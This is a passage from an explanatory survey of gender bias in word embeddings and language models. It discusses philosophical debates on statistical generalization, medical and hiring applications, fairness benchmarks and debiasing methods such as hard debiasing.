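The effect of an inaccurate estimate depends on how a program uses it. If 850 of 1,000 nurses are women, a program that always picks the likelier pronoun writes "she" for all of them and gets 150 wrong, whether its estimate is 85% or 95%. A program that picks pronouns at random, in proportion to its estimate, writes "he" about 150 times with the accurate estimate but only about 50 times with the inflated one, which removes two-thirds of the men from the text. Even with the accurate estimate, this program gets about 255 nurses wrong because it doesn't match pronouns to individual nurses. It reproduces the overall proportion but is wrong about more individual nurses than the program that always writes "she".

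The standard of accuracy also depends on the model's purpose. A model that imitates novels from the 1950s should portray nurses as those novels do, even where that misrepresents nurses today. If a model estimates how many uniforms a hospital needs in each cut, it should match the hospital's staff.

### Statistics that hold only under certain conditions

*Beyond accuracy* (Munton, 2019) argues that a statistical belief includes an unstated assumption about the circumstances in which the statistic holds, which Munton calls its modal profile. The modal profile determines which new cases one may legitimately apply the statistic to. Someone who has the right number but is wrong about its modal profile will make systematic errors when reasoning about new cases.

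Suppose elderly people in the United States are generally bad with computers, but elderly Europeans are excellent with them. If Bob concludes that Jan, an elderly person who has just moved from Europe, is bad with computers, his conclusion is unjustified even though his belief about elderly Americans is true. Word vectors make the same error easy because they aren't labeled with the time or place their associations apply to.

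This argument is much weaker against a program used only where its statistics hold. For a hospital in Ohio whose nurses resemble the national workforce, 85% is a good estimate of the share of women, even though the share would be different in a different society. A statistic's fragility is a reason to check it before applying it to a new place or time.

Many fragile statistics are harmless. In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, Basu expects half of the students in a Southern California class to stay away when it rains. This generalization would be a poor guide to students in Seattle, but nobody has grounds to complain about it. Munton accepts that harmless generalizations can have this flaw too, but thinks it can still explain why those about demographic groups cause particular concern. The explanation is plausible where people mistake the effects of discrimination for permanent facts.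 It doesn't cover someone who knows why the statistic holds and uses it unfairly anyway.

The boundary between fragile and stable generalizations is also blurred, since even average height depends partly on nutrition. Rudolph and colleagues considered defining stable facts as those that follow from a group's "essence", an underlying nature that its members supposedly share. They rejected the idea because they found its metaphysical assumptions extravagant and the idea itself morally suspect. Without that test, stability is probably a matter of degree.

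Antony gives a different reason to be wary of fragile generalizations. In Antony's view, some of them, such as "women want to be mothers", are true only because injustice has shaped the reality they describe. People often cite them as explanations, for example when someone asks why Harvard has so few women scientists. The answer implies that the trait is part of women's nature, and draws attention away from workplaces that make women, but not men, choose between children and a career.

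Psychologists have found that people easily fall into this way of thinking. In an experiment by Gelman and Heyman, some children heard that Rosie was "a carrot-eater", which suggests a kind of person rather than just a habit, while others heard that she ate carrots whenever she could. The first group saw eating carrots as a more lasting trait of hers.

This is an objection to asserting a generalization in certain contexts. An economist could cite the same fact about women, without raising this objection, as evidence that employers treat mothers badly. No one offers a file of vectors as an explanation, so the objection applies mainly to what a system tells its users.

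Relying on accurate statistics may have another drawback. Munton (2023) argues in *Lost in (Modal) Space* that matching our beliefs to the evidence can help us know the world as it is but make it harder to learn how it could be. A person who always pictures a woman when reading about a nurse will usually be right, but may find it harder to see how easily the profession could be different.

### Treating people as individuals

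Bob leaves Jan off a basketball team because she is a woman, women are on average shorter than men, and he assumes that being short is a disadvantage in basketball. Both generalizations may be true and stable, yet Rudolph and colleagues call this a clear case of gender bias. They argue that people have a claim to be judged on their own merits, so Bob treated Jan unfairly by judging her by the average of a group, however good his statistics were.

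The example makes the argument look easier than it is, because Bob can presumably see how tall Jan is. Once he knows her height, he learns nothing more about it from the average height of women. If he uses the average anyway, he reasons badly and also treats her unfairly. To test the moral premise separately, suppose he has only a list of names and must choose between Jan and Joe. The average now gives him some evidence, and choosing Joe might slightly improve his chances of winning. Jan can still complain that he should have held a tryout. If he had no time for one, it is harder to say what he owed her, though it may have been a coin toss.

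A duty to treat people as individuals can't forbid all generalizations. A coach who holds a tryout relies on the generalization that people who play well in tryouts generally play well in matches. Basu endorses the philosopher Lawrence Blum's view that failing to see someone as an individual is a moral fault, but concedes that it is notoriously hard to say exactly what the requirement means. A modest version would require Bob to use what he knows about Jan, and to find out more where that is easy, before he relies on an average. This version explains the complaint about the tryout and still allows some use of statistics.

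Basu finds support in the law. Suppose a bus sideswipes your car at night, and 80% of the buses in town belong to the Blue Bus Company. In a civil case you only have to show that your claim is more likely than not, but the 80% alone won't win it. You would have a much better chance with an eyewitness, even one who is right less than 80% of the time. Basu thinks this is because a verdict based on the share of buses would be unfair to the company. But a bus company isn't a person, so a duty to see people as individuals can't fully explain why courts reject such evidence.

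### When the evidence supports an unfair belief

In an unjust society, accuracy and fairness can seem to require different beliefs. Basu imagines a restaurant where, because of historical discrimination, 90% of the valets are Black. If a customer sees a Black man standing outside, the evidence seems to favor handing him the car keys. Barack Obama has said that every Black professional man of his age has had someone hand him their keys while he waited for his own car.

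The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the share of valets who are Black differs from the share of Black men outside who are valets. Suppose the restaurant has 10 valets, 9 of them Black, and 60 male guests, 12 of them Black. If all these men are equally likely to be standing outside, the chance that a Black man there is a valet is 9/21, or about 43%, so a customer who assumed he was one would be wrong more often than right.

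Cosine similarity can cause the same confusion because it is symmetric. The cosine between "nurse" and "woman" is the same in either order, so it can't distinguish "most nurses are women", which is true, from "most women are nurses", which is false. A program that uses this cosine to guess a nurse's gender relies on a good statistic, but one that uses it to guess a woman's job relies on a very poor one.

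Sometimes the evidence supports an unfair assumption. The philosopher Tamar Gendler discusses a case from historian John Hope Franklin's autobiography, in which a woman at a Washington club assumes that a Black man is on the staff. In Basu's version of the case, all the staff are Black and few of the members are. If 20 staff and 5 Black members were present, the assumption would be right 80% of the time, but it would still insult the Black members.

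Gendler concludes that people in such a society face a tragic dilemma, since they must either ignore evidence or make assumptions about people based on race. Jennifer Saul objects that this makes opponents of racism look irrational. Another response is that morality and rationality are separate standards, and that there is no answer to which should take priority when they conflict. Basu finds this implausible, because saving a drowning child is plainly a better reason to act than keeping your clothes dry. A third response is to weigh moral and rational considerations against each other, but it isn't clear that fairness and accuracy can be compared on a common scale.

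Basu denies that there is a conflict. On this view, called moral encroachment, a belief that carries more moral risk needs more evidence to justify it. The idea builds on cases with no moral content. If your wife thinks the bank is open on Saturday, her word may be enough when you are in no hurry to deposit your pay, but not when a late deposit would mean overdraft fees. Your evidence is the same in both cases, but a mistake would cost you more in the second. Similarly, skin color may be evidence that someone is a valet, but not enough to justify believing it.

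Basu admits that raising the standard of evidence for moral reasons could create a new unfairness. If beliefs about Black people need more evidence, people can judge white people more freely. Basu answers that moral considerations can also lower the standard, for instance for believing victims of sexual assault. But that answer requires a rule for when to raise the standard and when to lower it.

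Other philosophers object to the basic idea. According to *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?*, most theories of this kind assume that the statistical evidence is good without examining its reliability. The restaurant example shows how much reliability can matter. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, argue from general principles about belief and justification that complete harmony between moral and epistemic demands is implausible. Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, contrasts moral encroachment with evidentialism, the view that only evidence and truth bear on whether a belief is justified. Gardiner's example is the belief that a woman at a firm is "probably" an administrative assistant. Requiring more evidence before a definite conclusion doesn't obviously address this belief, because it already allows for error.

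For software, one can avoid much of this dispute by setting the standard for actions instead of beliefs. Let p be the probability that an assumption is right, C the cost of acting on it when it is wrong, and A the cost of asking or looking further. If asking would settle the matter, a program should act on the assumption only if

(1 − p) × C < A.

If a wrong assumption does 50 times as much harm as asking a question, the program should ask unless the assumption is more than 98% likely to be right. It can keep its accurate estimate of 85% and still ask. This approach won't satisfy people who think a racist belief wrongs its target even if nobody acts on it, but it covers most of what we could demand of a program that handles job applications. Someone still has to make a moral judgment about how harmful a wrong assumption is.

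### Could anyone do without biases?

Antony argues that a reasoner who followed the evidence without any prior leanings, as objectivity might seem to require, would know less than we do. Any finite body of evidence is logically compatible with infinitely many hypotheses. People still learn a great deal, so something besides the evidence must narrow the choice, such as a preference for simple explanations or the inborn expectations that help children learn grammar. Antony calls these leanings biases, and considers a bias bad when it operates in the wrong environment. If injustice has shaped a society, our ordinary habits of generalizing will pick up its effects and mislead us about the people who live there.

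Rudolph and colleagues doubt the first step. They cite the philosopher John Norton, who argues that evidence rarely supports actual rival scientific theories equally well, even if logic permits endless alternatives. Kelly replies to Johnson and other critics in *In Defense of Bias*, objecting that many typical cases of bias have little to do with gaps in the evidence. The basketball example seems to be one of these, since Bob has plenty of evidence about Jan and disregards it.

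Antony's argument fits embeddings in one respect. The same training that brings "nurse" close to "woman" also brings it close to "hospital", so switching off the capacity to generalize would remove the useful association along with the unwanted one. But the argument doesn't justify any particular association. Antony wants to repair the environment, and a developer who can't do that before release still has to choose what the product does with the associations it has learned.

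### When an average overrides the evidence

A program can also go wrong by applying a good generalization after the evidence has made it irrelevant. In 2022 Deery and Bailey reported a test in which Google Translate correctly translated "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse." into Turkish. When it translated the Turkish back into English, the second sentence became "She is a nurse."

The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean either "he" or "she", so the program had to infer the nurse's gender. Without context, "she" would be the better guess. Since 2018 Google had offered both pronouns for isolated sentences such as "o bir doktor" ("he or she is a doctor"). Here the word "brother" shows that the nurse is a man, and it would do so even if 99% of nurses were women. Even when the generalization is accurate, the program can still err at the third of Johnson's steps, where it draws a conclusion about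 one person.

If Google Translate handled each sentence separately, "brother" never influenced the pronoun, and giving the program more context would have helped more than changing its vectors. Deery and Bailey also point out that such systems learn translation as a single task, without first training a separate language model. The example therefore shows how a group average can override evidence about an individual, but it doesn't show that a set of word embeddings caused the mistake.

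*Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) tested whether evidence in the same sentence has more effect. The study used BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each context, so the vector for "plumber" in "the woman is a plumber" can reflect both the general association between plumbers and men and the evidence that this plumber is a woman.

Researchers trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words. To find a gender direction, they collected the vectors of paired words such as "king" and "queen" from many sentences and trained a classifier to separate the male vectors from the female. By the twentieth pass through the training text, the classifier was about 92% accurate, even on words it had not seen, so the model clearly encoded gender.

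The test used 5,148 short sentences of the form "the woman is a plumber", with jobs from Dutch labor statistics. The researchers called a sentence stereotypical if most people in the job were of the subject's gender. They then checked whether the vector for the job title fell on the side of the gender direction that matched the subject's gender. It did in 82.5% of the stereotypical sentences but in only 43.7% of the others, which is worse than guessing.

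Dutch grammar complicates the result. Many job titles have a feminine form, such as "verpleegster" for a female nurse, and a form without a feminine ending, such as "verpleger", which was historically masculine but is now often used for everyone. When the title had a feminine ending, its vector matched a female subject in 97% of stereotypical sentences and 83% of the others. Without the ending, the figures were 60% and 9%, so when a woman held a mostly male job, the vector was on the male side 91% of the time.

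Rearranging the figures for unmarked titles shows how little the subject mattered:

| Most people in the job are | Subject of the sentence | Job titles on the female side |
|---|---|---|
| men | man | 7% |
| men | woman | 9% |
| women | man | 60% |
| women | woman | 60% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman moved the share by at most two percentage points, while changing the kind of job moved it by more than 50.

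Klein and colleagues caution that their gender direction mixes grammar with stereotypes, so an unmarked title might lie on the male side partly because of its masculine history. But grammar can't explain the result for sentences about men in mostly female jobs. These sentences used the same historically masculine forms, and 60% of the titles still fell on the female side, so the association between the job and women must have outweighed both the grammar and the word "man".

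The model is small and was trained on far less text than commercial models, so the percentages may not carry over to them. Klein and colleagues also measured vectors, not how a finished system uses them. The vector for "woman" may still carry the information that the subject is a woman, and a translation program could use it. But a program that used only the vector for "plumber" would almost always treat her as a man.

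## Associations that a task needs

A medical search engine would give worse answers if it lost the association between ovarian cancer and women, but a program that ranks job applicants would work just as well if "plumber" were no closer to "man" than to "woman". In principle, one can test whether a task needs an association by removing only that association and checking whether the results get worse.

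An association can pass this test for one application and fail it for another. When a woman searches for "bloating and pelvic pain", the link between ovarian cancer and women helps the search engine put the right pages near the top. Now suppose that the same vectors rank candidates for a programming job, and that an applicant's résumé mentions a charity run for ovarian cancer research. The link pulls the résumé towards the female words and away from "programmer", which lies closer to the male ones. Associations between gender and occupations can change status too, since one that does an employer no good may still be useful to a historian. (Captioning, speech recognition and dialogue systems each have needs of their own.)

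### Which words are gendered by definition

Definitional associations, such as the one between "queen" and "female", are the easiest to defend, because a program without them would confuse words with different meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to preserve them when they altered the Google News embedding, so they listed gender-specific words and treated every other word as neutral.

They looked up 26,377 common words and phrases in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, using the most frequent sense of each. They picked out words whose definitions contained any of 14 terms, such as "female", "man" or "wife". Some of the hundreds of candidates were plainly not gendered, such as "mating", which WordNet defines as the pairing of a male and a female. The researchers then reviewed the candidates by hand, with web search in mind, and kept 218. When in doubt, they called a word neutral. They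 removed "vest", although its definition mentions men, because people of every gender wear every kind of clothing.

The full embedding has 3 million words and phrases, far too many to check by hand. The researchers therefore trained a linear classifier to separate the 218 words from the others they had looked up, and ran it on the remaining vocabulary. It added 6,231 words, for a total of 6,449. Its accuracy was over 99%, which means little, because a program that called every word neutral would also have been right 99% of the time. The F-score is more informative. It combines the share of the classifier's gender-specific labels that are right with the share of gender-specific words that it finds, and it was only 0.63. If those two shares were equal, more than a third of the words that the classifier labeled gender-specific would not belong on the list. (Accuracy was 95% in a test that gave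 the gender-specific words as much total weight as the neutral ones.)

Such mistakes matter because methods of this kind leave the listed words unchanged. A stereotypical word that the classifier wrongly labels as gender-specific keeps its stereotype, as Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) point out in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*.

Even the words that people chose by hand are debatable. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention "beard", though some women have beards, and "estrogen", though men have small amounts of it. Both are on the list of 218 words. They leave out "rabbi", noting that Reform Jewish congregations recognize female rabbis, but a developer whose program served only Orthodox congregations might add it. None of these words is gendered by definition, as "queen" is. The association between beards and men is descriptive, and it is so strong and harmless that few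 people would want to weaken it. The list also includes "deer" and "lion", presumably because their dictionary entries mention antlers and manes.

Some words are gendered in only one of their senses. The profession of nursing is open to everyone, but Bolukbasi and colleagues regard nursing a baby as specific to women. A static embedding has one vector for both senses, so treating "nursing" as either gender-specific or neutral is wrong for one of them. "Grandfather" belongs on the list of gender-specific words as the name of a relative, but it is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". "Grandmother" has no such use, and a program that predicts text needs that difference. A method that made the two words identical apart from gender would erase it.

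A word that is gendered by definition can also carry a stereotype. "Hostess" is on the list of such words, and eight out of ten crowd workers still found its pairing with "bartender" stereotypical after the researchers had altered the embedding.

Kaneko and Bollegala use four groups of words instead of two: feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotypical. They want to keep the associations of "beard" with men and "bikini" with women, which could help a system that recommends products. Under the rule that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to clothing, "bikini" would be neutral. The two teams had different applications in mind, and Bolukbasi and colleagues say that the choice of which words count as definitional is subjective and should ideally suit the application.

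### Gender in medicine

Many useful associations have no basis in the meaning of a word. The definition of osteoporosis doesn't mention women, but a program that suggests diagnoses should take into account that women have it much more often than men.

Gray and Wu (2025), two researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, built tests around such facts in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*. They grouped medical conditions by how unequally they affect the sexes. The first list has conditions with a sex ratio of at least 99 to 1, such as prostate cancer. The second adds conditions with a ratio of at least 3 to 1, such as color blindness. The third has conditions that are about equally common in men and women, such as meningitis. A model suited to diagnosis should associate the conditions on the first two lists with gender, but not those on the third. BioBERT, a language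 model trained on biomedical abstracts, showed this pattern. BioGPT, also trained on biomedical text, showed significant associations on all three lists.

Their score is the standard deviation of WEAT effect sizes over 100 random draws of gender words. A standard deviation doesn't show the direction of an association, so a model that linked prostate cancer with women could score just as high. For BioBERT, a separate analysis found that words such as "she" and "woman" were close to the conditions more common in women. Gray and Wu don't treat a high score as good in itself. A strong link between breast cancer and women could lead a program to overlook the disease in men. Gray and Wu leave health professionals to decide which associations suit a particular use.

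An application may require associations between diseases and gender, but those in its word vectors can be wrong. Sogancioglu and colleagues found that clinical embeddings associated depression with men, although women are more likely to have it.

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) found errors of this kind in a BERT model they had trained on about 2 million notes from a hospital's records of intensive care patients. They gave the model sentences such as "this is a 45-year-old ___ with a history of diabetes" and measured how much naming the condition changed the probability of male and female words. Naming hypertension made male words more likely and female words less likely, though the condition is about equally common in both sexes. The mix of patients at the hospital doesn't explain this very well, because men made up 56% of those with hypertension and about the same share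 of the researchers' largest sample. For mental illness, the model favored male words even though 52% of the patients with that condition were women.

"Hurtful Words: Quantifying Biases in Clinical Contextual Word Embeddings" reports some associations that no medical task needs. SciBERT, the starting point for the paper's own model, was given a note about a patient who "became belligerent and violent" and had to fill in where the patient was sent. It filled in "hospital" for white patients and "prison" for Black patients.

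Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on their model's vectors to predict 57 outcomes, including death in the hospital and various diagnoses. They looked mainly at recall, the share of patients with a condition whom the classifier detects. Recall differed significantly between men and women in 13 of the 57 tasks, and was higher for men in eight of those. The researchers then tried to remove gender from the vectors by training a second network to predict a patient's gender and training the model to make those predictions fail. This reduced the number of tasks with a significant gap in recall from 13 to nine. However, 20 tasks still had a gap in specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the classifier correctly clears, and a new classifier could still recover gender from the vectors.

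They doubt that complete removal would be desirable anyway. If a program has no information about gender, direct or indirect, it has to flag the same share of women as of men. Suppose a disease affects 60 out of 1,000 women and 20 out of 1,000 men. A program that flags 40 of each will miss at least 20 sick women and wrongly flag at least 20 healthy men.

### Adding information about women

Medical text also contains too little information about women. In *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, Agmon, Gillis and colleagues (2022) compared clinical trials with the records of a large Israeli health provider. Women made up 51% of the provider's patients with liver cirrhosis but only 30% of the participants in trials on it. Women were overrepresented in fibromyalgia trials, making up 56% of the patients but 92% of the participants.

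To get vectors better suited to female patients, the researchers gave more weight to trials with more women. They matched 16,772 abstracts with participant data. They then trained word2vec on a text that left out an abstract if its trial had no women, and included it once for up to 10 women, 10 times for 11 to 100, and 20 times for more than 100. For comparison, they trained ordinary vectors on a text with every abstract included once.

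The main test was to predict which pairs of diseases tend to occur together in women, according to the records of 2 million patients. Performance rose from 0.81 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The weighted vectors did significantly better for 77 of 265 diseases and significantly worse for two, Alzheimer's disease and gastroenteritis. In data from an American hospital, the average error in predicting how long women would stay fell from 4.66 to 4.59 days. Predictions of which women would need to return to intensive care improved from 0.67 to 0.69 on the same scale.

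Some of these gains may come from favoring large trials rather than from better information about women. The weights depend on the number of women in a trial, not their share, so a trial with 150 women and 2,000 men counts as much as one with 150 women and no men. Large trials therefore tend to get more weight, and they tend to be more reliable for men as well as women. That would help explain why the error for men's hospital stays also fell, from 4.64 to 4.60 days.

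The experiment also didn't test whether medical vectors need gender information, because the ordinary vectors contained it too. Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024) came closer to such a test in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*. They trained a small BERT model on abstracts of clinical trials and then removed gender information from a copy of it in 35 rounds. The removal reduced a simple classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated diseases and drugs from female-associated ones from 93% to 37%. The altered model was worse than the original at predicting both readmission and length of stay, and for length of stay it did worse than a model that had never seen a medical text.

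The researchers conclude that gender carries valuable clinical information, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing gender. They acknowledge that the removal may have damaged other information. The model's vectors have only 128 dimensions, so if each round removed one, more than a quarter were gone. Removing the same number of random directions would have been a useful control. The prediction program also received each patient's demographic details separately. The vectors lost the gender associations of diseases and drugs, which may matter less when a program has those details.

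Their own alternative doesn't remove gender information. Trials have included more women over time, so they trained the model to make abstracts from 2010–2013 resemble those from 2016–2018. Scores for predicting readmission rose from 0.62 to 0.64 for women and from 0.64 to 0.66 for men. The average error in predicting length of stay fell by 0.06 days for both. The method therefore helped women without making predictions worse for men, but on these figures it didn't narrow the gap between them. The earlier method of repeating abstracts did not work well with BERT.

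Gender isn't relevant to every task in medicine. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* compared summaries of care records that differed only in the patient's gender. Google's Gemma model listed "delirium, chest infection, and Covid-19" when the patient was a man, but wrote "health complications" when the patient was a woman. A doctor may need to know the patient's gender to interpret these illnesses, but a summary should list them for either patient.

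### Why predictive value is not enough

Someone could defend gender associations in hiring software, as in medicine, by arguing that the task needs gender if it improves the predictions. Bolukbasi and colleagues concede that an association such as that between "computer programmer" and "he" could capture useful statistics in specific applications. They still recommend erring on the side of neutrality, because programs might amplify stereotypes.

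The problem with the argument is that the program predicts whom the company would hire, not who can do the job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, applied to a company in the past, and it hired 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A program trained on these decisions to classify résumés can do no better than 50% without information about gender. With it, the program can predict that the company will hire every man and no woman, and be right 60% of the time. Removing gender would therefore make the program worse at imitating the company's past decisions, but that matters only if the aim is to imitate them.

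An association therefore needs a defensible target as well as predictive value. The system's builder should be able to justify predicting the outcome, and the data should record that outcome rather than someone's biased judgment of it. Medical data can fail this requirement too. Zhang and colleagues took their diagnoses from codes assigned by a hospital's billing department, and they acknowledge that these may contain errors or biases. They also cite research showing that doctors underdiagnose heart disease in women. A classifier trained on recorded diagnoses would find gender predictive partly because doctors missed cases in women, and it could go on missing such cases. Length of stay is a reasonable target for planning hospital beds, but it is a poorer measure of how ill patients are because it also depends on the care they receive.

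The association must also add something to the evidence about the individual, which women's average height did not do once Bob knew how tall Jan was. If Y is the outcome, E the evidence about a person and G the person's gender, then gender adds nothing when

P(Y | E, G) = P(Y | E).

An employer can ask programmers to write some code, for instance. The equation may not hold exactly, since any real test is imperfect, but a small gain in accuracy is a weak reason to use gender when a better test is easy to give. A medical search engine, by contrast, often has only a few words to go on and can't examine anyone.

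These two requirements rule out the résumé classifier, but an association can meet both and still be unacceptable. An employer might find that gender predicts how long people stay in a job, and have no other way to tell in advance. American law would still generally forbid the company to prefer men on that basis. The case also differs morally from diagnosis, because a patient usually benefits from an accurate guess about her own health, whereas a woman who doesn't get the job is harmed by the employer's guess.

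### When treating groups differently is correct

Even employment law sometimes lets or requires employers to treat groups differently. A synagogue looking for an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. A clothing store that bans headwear for staff can prohibit a baseball cap at an interview, but may have to allow a hijab. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give these examples in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, where they argue that fairness sometimes requires a system to distinguish between groups. They found that 32 of 37 published fairness tests for language models are based on the assumption that a fair model treats all groups alike.

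Wang and colleagues separate descriptive questions, which have factual answers, from normative ones, which depend on values. For example, whether the law lets the synagogue restrict its search is a descriptive question, while whether employers should try to recruit more Black management analysts is a normative one. A third type of test measures associations, such as by comparing the jobs a model gives to women and men, without specifying whether the output should match the world as it is or as it ought to be. They consider such tests too underspecified to show whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should.

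They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four descriptive and four normative. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and the other half for treating them alike. Let A be the number of questions in the first half on which a model picks the right group, and F the number in the second half on which it wrongly picks one group over the other. The two scores are

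difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + F).

Guessing scores about one third on both measures. A model that always distinguished between the groups, and always picked the right group in the first half, would score 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

The researchers tested ten language models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, had nearly perfect scores on existing fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased made difference awareness worse in almost every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would, given such instructions, answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences led them to also distinguish between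 groups where they shouldn't.

Low scores are harder to interpret on the normative questions than on the descriptive ones. Answers that oppose special efforts to recruit Black analysts are scored as wrong on some questions, but many people would give the same answers. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values, and they advise against averaging the eight scores. The questions also mainly reflect American or Western norms and leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently.

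A task can need even a prejudicial association. Wang and colleagues hold that calling a Muslim a terrorist does more harm than calling an atheist one, because the first remark repeats a stereotype. A program that helps moderators decide which comments to review first can't make that distinction unless it represents the stereotype in some way. Similarly, a model needs the association between women and shopping to recognize a sexist joke that relies on it. Such an association would do harm if the moderation program used it to judge the people who write the comments.

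Language models may have such knowledge and not use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler answer. They had ten models, including some from 2026, decide whether the situation in each normative question called for equal or different treatment before answering it. This two-step method gave higher difference awareness than any of four other ways of prompting in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

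The result fits their explanation, but difference awareness also rises when a model simply distinguishes between groups more often, so one has to check contextual awareness too. When the researchers corrected the models' first decisions, the final answers didn't always improve, and sometimes they got worse.

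## Methods for altering embeddings

An engineer can weaken an association by changing the trained vectors, the training algorithm, or the training text. In each case, someone has to decide what to remove and what to keep. This is usually the person who writes the word lists, but in some methods it is whoever labels words for a classifier, or the editors of a dictionary.

### Hard debiasing

The most drastic approach is to delete gender from all words. Ben Schmidt proposed doing this in 2015 by removing a separate direction for each of several pairs of gendered words. This also erases the gender difference between "queen" and "king", which is part of their meaning. Hard debiasing, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, avoids this by keeping gender in the words on a list of gender-specific terms.

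Every other word goes through a step called neutralizing, which removes the word's component along the gender direction g and rescales the rest to length 1:

w′ = w(⊥) / ‖w(⊥)‖, where w(⊥) = w − (w · g)g.

In the toy vocabulary, this sets the first number of each occupation to zero. Nurse moves from (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) to about (0, 0.73, 0.68), and its cosine with both she and he becomes 0.41. Its cosines with the other occupations change much less, as the figures for indirect bias showed. The cosine with receptionist stays at 0.96, and the cosine with captain moves from −0.28 to −0.06.

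Neutralizing is enough for she and he because they differ only in gender in the toy vocabulary. Real pairs often differ in other ways too. In the Google News embedding, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and gender alone would not explain the whole gap. If we add grandmother (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and grandfather (−0.6, 0, 0.8) to the toy vocabulary, the neutralized nurse has a cosine of 0.80 with grandmother but only 0.55 with grandfather, because nurse and grandmother both have a large second number.

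A further step, equalizing, closes this gap. For a pair of words with average μ, it calculates

ν = μ − μ(g)

w′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w(g) − μ(g)) / ‖w(g) − μ(g)‖,

where w(g) and μ(g) are the parts of w and μ along the gender direction. Both words get the same non-gender part, ν. The other term places them at equal distances on either side of it, just far enough out to have length 1. Grandmother and grandfather become (0.70, 0.32, 0.64) and (−0.70, 0.32, 0.64), and nurse has a cosine of 0.67 with each.

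Without subtracting μ(g), "male" and "female" would end up with identical vectors, because both words lie on the female side of the gender direction in Google News. "Male" may lie there because people often use it in phrases like "male nurse."

So people make three choices here: the pairs that define gender, the words to spare, and the pairs to equalize. Equalizing also has a cost, since it erases legitimate differences such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a soft version, which looks for a single linear transformation T of the whole embedding that minimizes

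‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖².

The columns of W are the vectors of all the words, the columns of N are the vectors of the neutral words, and B is the gender direction. The first term penalizes changes to the dot products between word vectors, and the second penalizes any gender component left in the neutral words. The engineer chooses λ, which sets how much distortion to accept for a given reduction in bias, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralizing.

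### The first results

To test hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated she–he analogies again and asked crowd workers to judge them. The share of the top 150 analogies that most workers considered stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%, while the number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Soft debiasing was less effective.

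The vectors seemed as useful as before. Scores on two tests of word similarity went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0. Some indirect associations weakened too. "Infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" among the five occupations nearest the softball end of the line between softball and football.

The fall in stereotypical analogies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method removes the direction that the program uses to find them. Ethayarajh and colleagues also objected that generating new analogies doesn't show which of the old ones survive. They applied the same kind of projection to skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and tracked analogies that had been strongly gendered. The projection was meant to remove stereotypical analogies and keep appropriate ones, but when they exempted the words on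 the original study's expanded list, 80.0% of the stereotypical analogies survived and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones did.

They blame the list, which included "wolf cub" and "au lait" but left out "godfather". Their own rule needs no such list. It calculates one direction from pairs like man and woman and another from stereotypical pairs like doctor and midwife, and alters a word only if its component along the stereotype direction is larger than its component along the first. With this rule, 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotypical ones remained. The test may overstate how well the rule works, because the rule relies on stereotypical analogies. Still, the projection was the same with the list and with the rule, so the difference in results comes entirely from the choice of words to alter.

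### What remains after hard debiasing

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the altered vectors still contain the associations in another form. They used the hard-debiased Google News vectors and gender-neutral GloVe, which Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had trained from scratch. Gender-neutral GloVe adds terms to GloVe's training objective that push the difference between listed male and female words into the last number of each vector, which a user can then drop. The added terms also keep the rest of each neutral word's vector perpendicular to the gender direction. The people who compile the lists of male and female words decide what counts as gender.

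Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition and ranked the rest by their original position between "he" and "she". They took the 500 words nearest each end and used a clustering program to sort them into two groups by their altered vectors alone. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most strongly gendered words and had it predict the original gender association of the other 4,000. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tests.

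| Test | Google News | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original association | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the original association | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between a word's original association and that of its neighbors | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

The toy vocabulary shows why. Hard debiasing moves "nurse" away from "she" but leaves it close to "receptionist" and, in the real embedding, to "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT tests, using male and female names in place of words like "she" that the methods handle explicitly. In both embeddings, the names were still significantly associated with career or family words, and with mathematics, science or arts words. The weakest result, for science after hard debiasing, had a p-value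 of 0.047.

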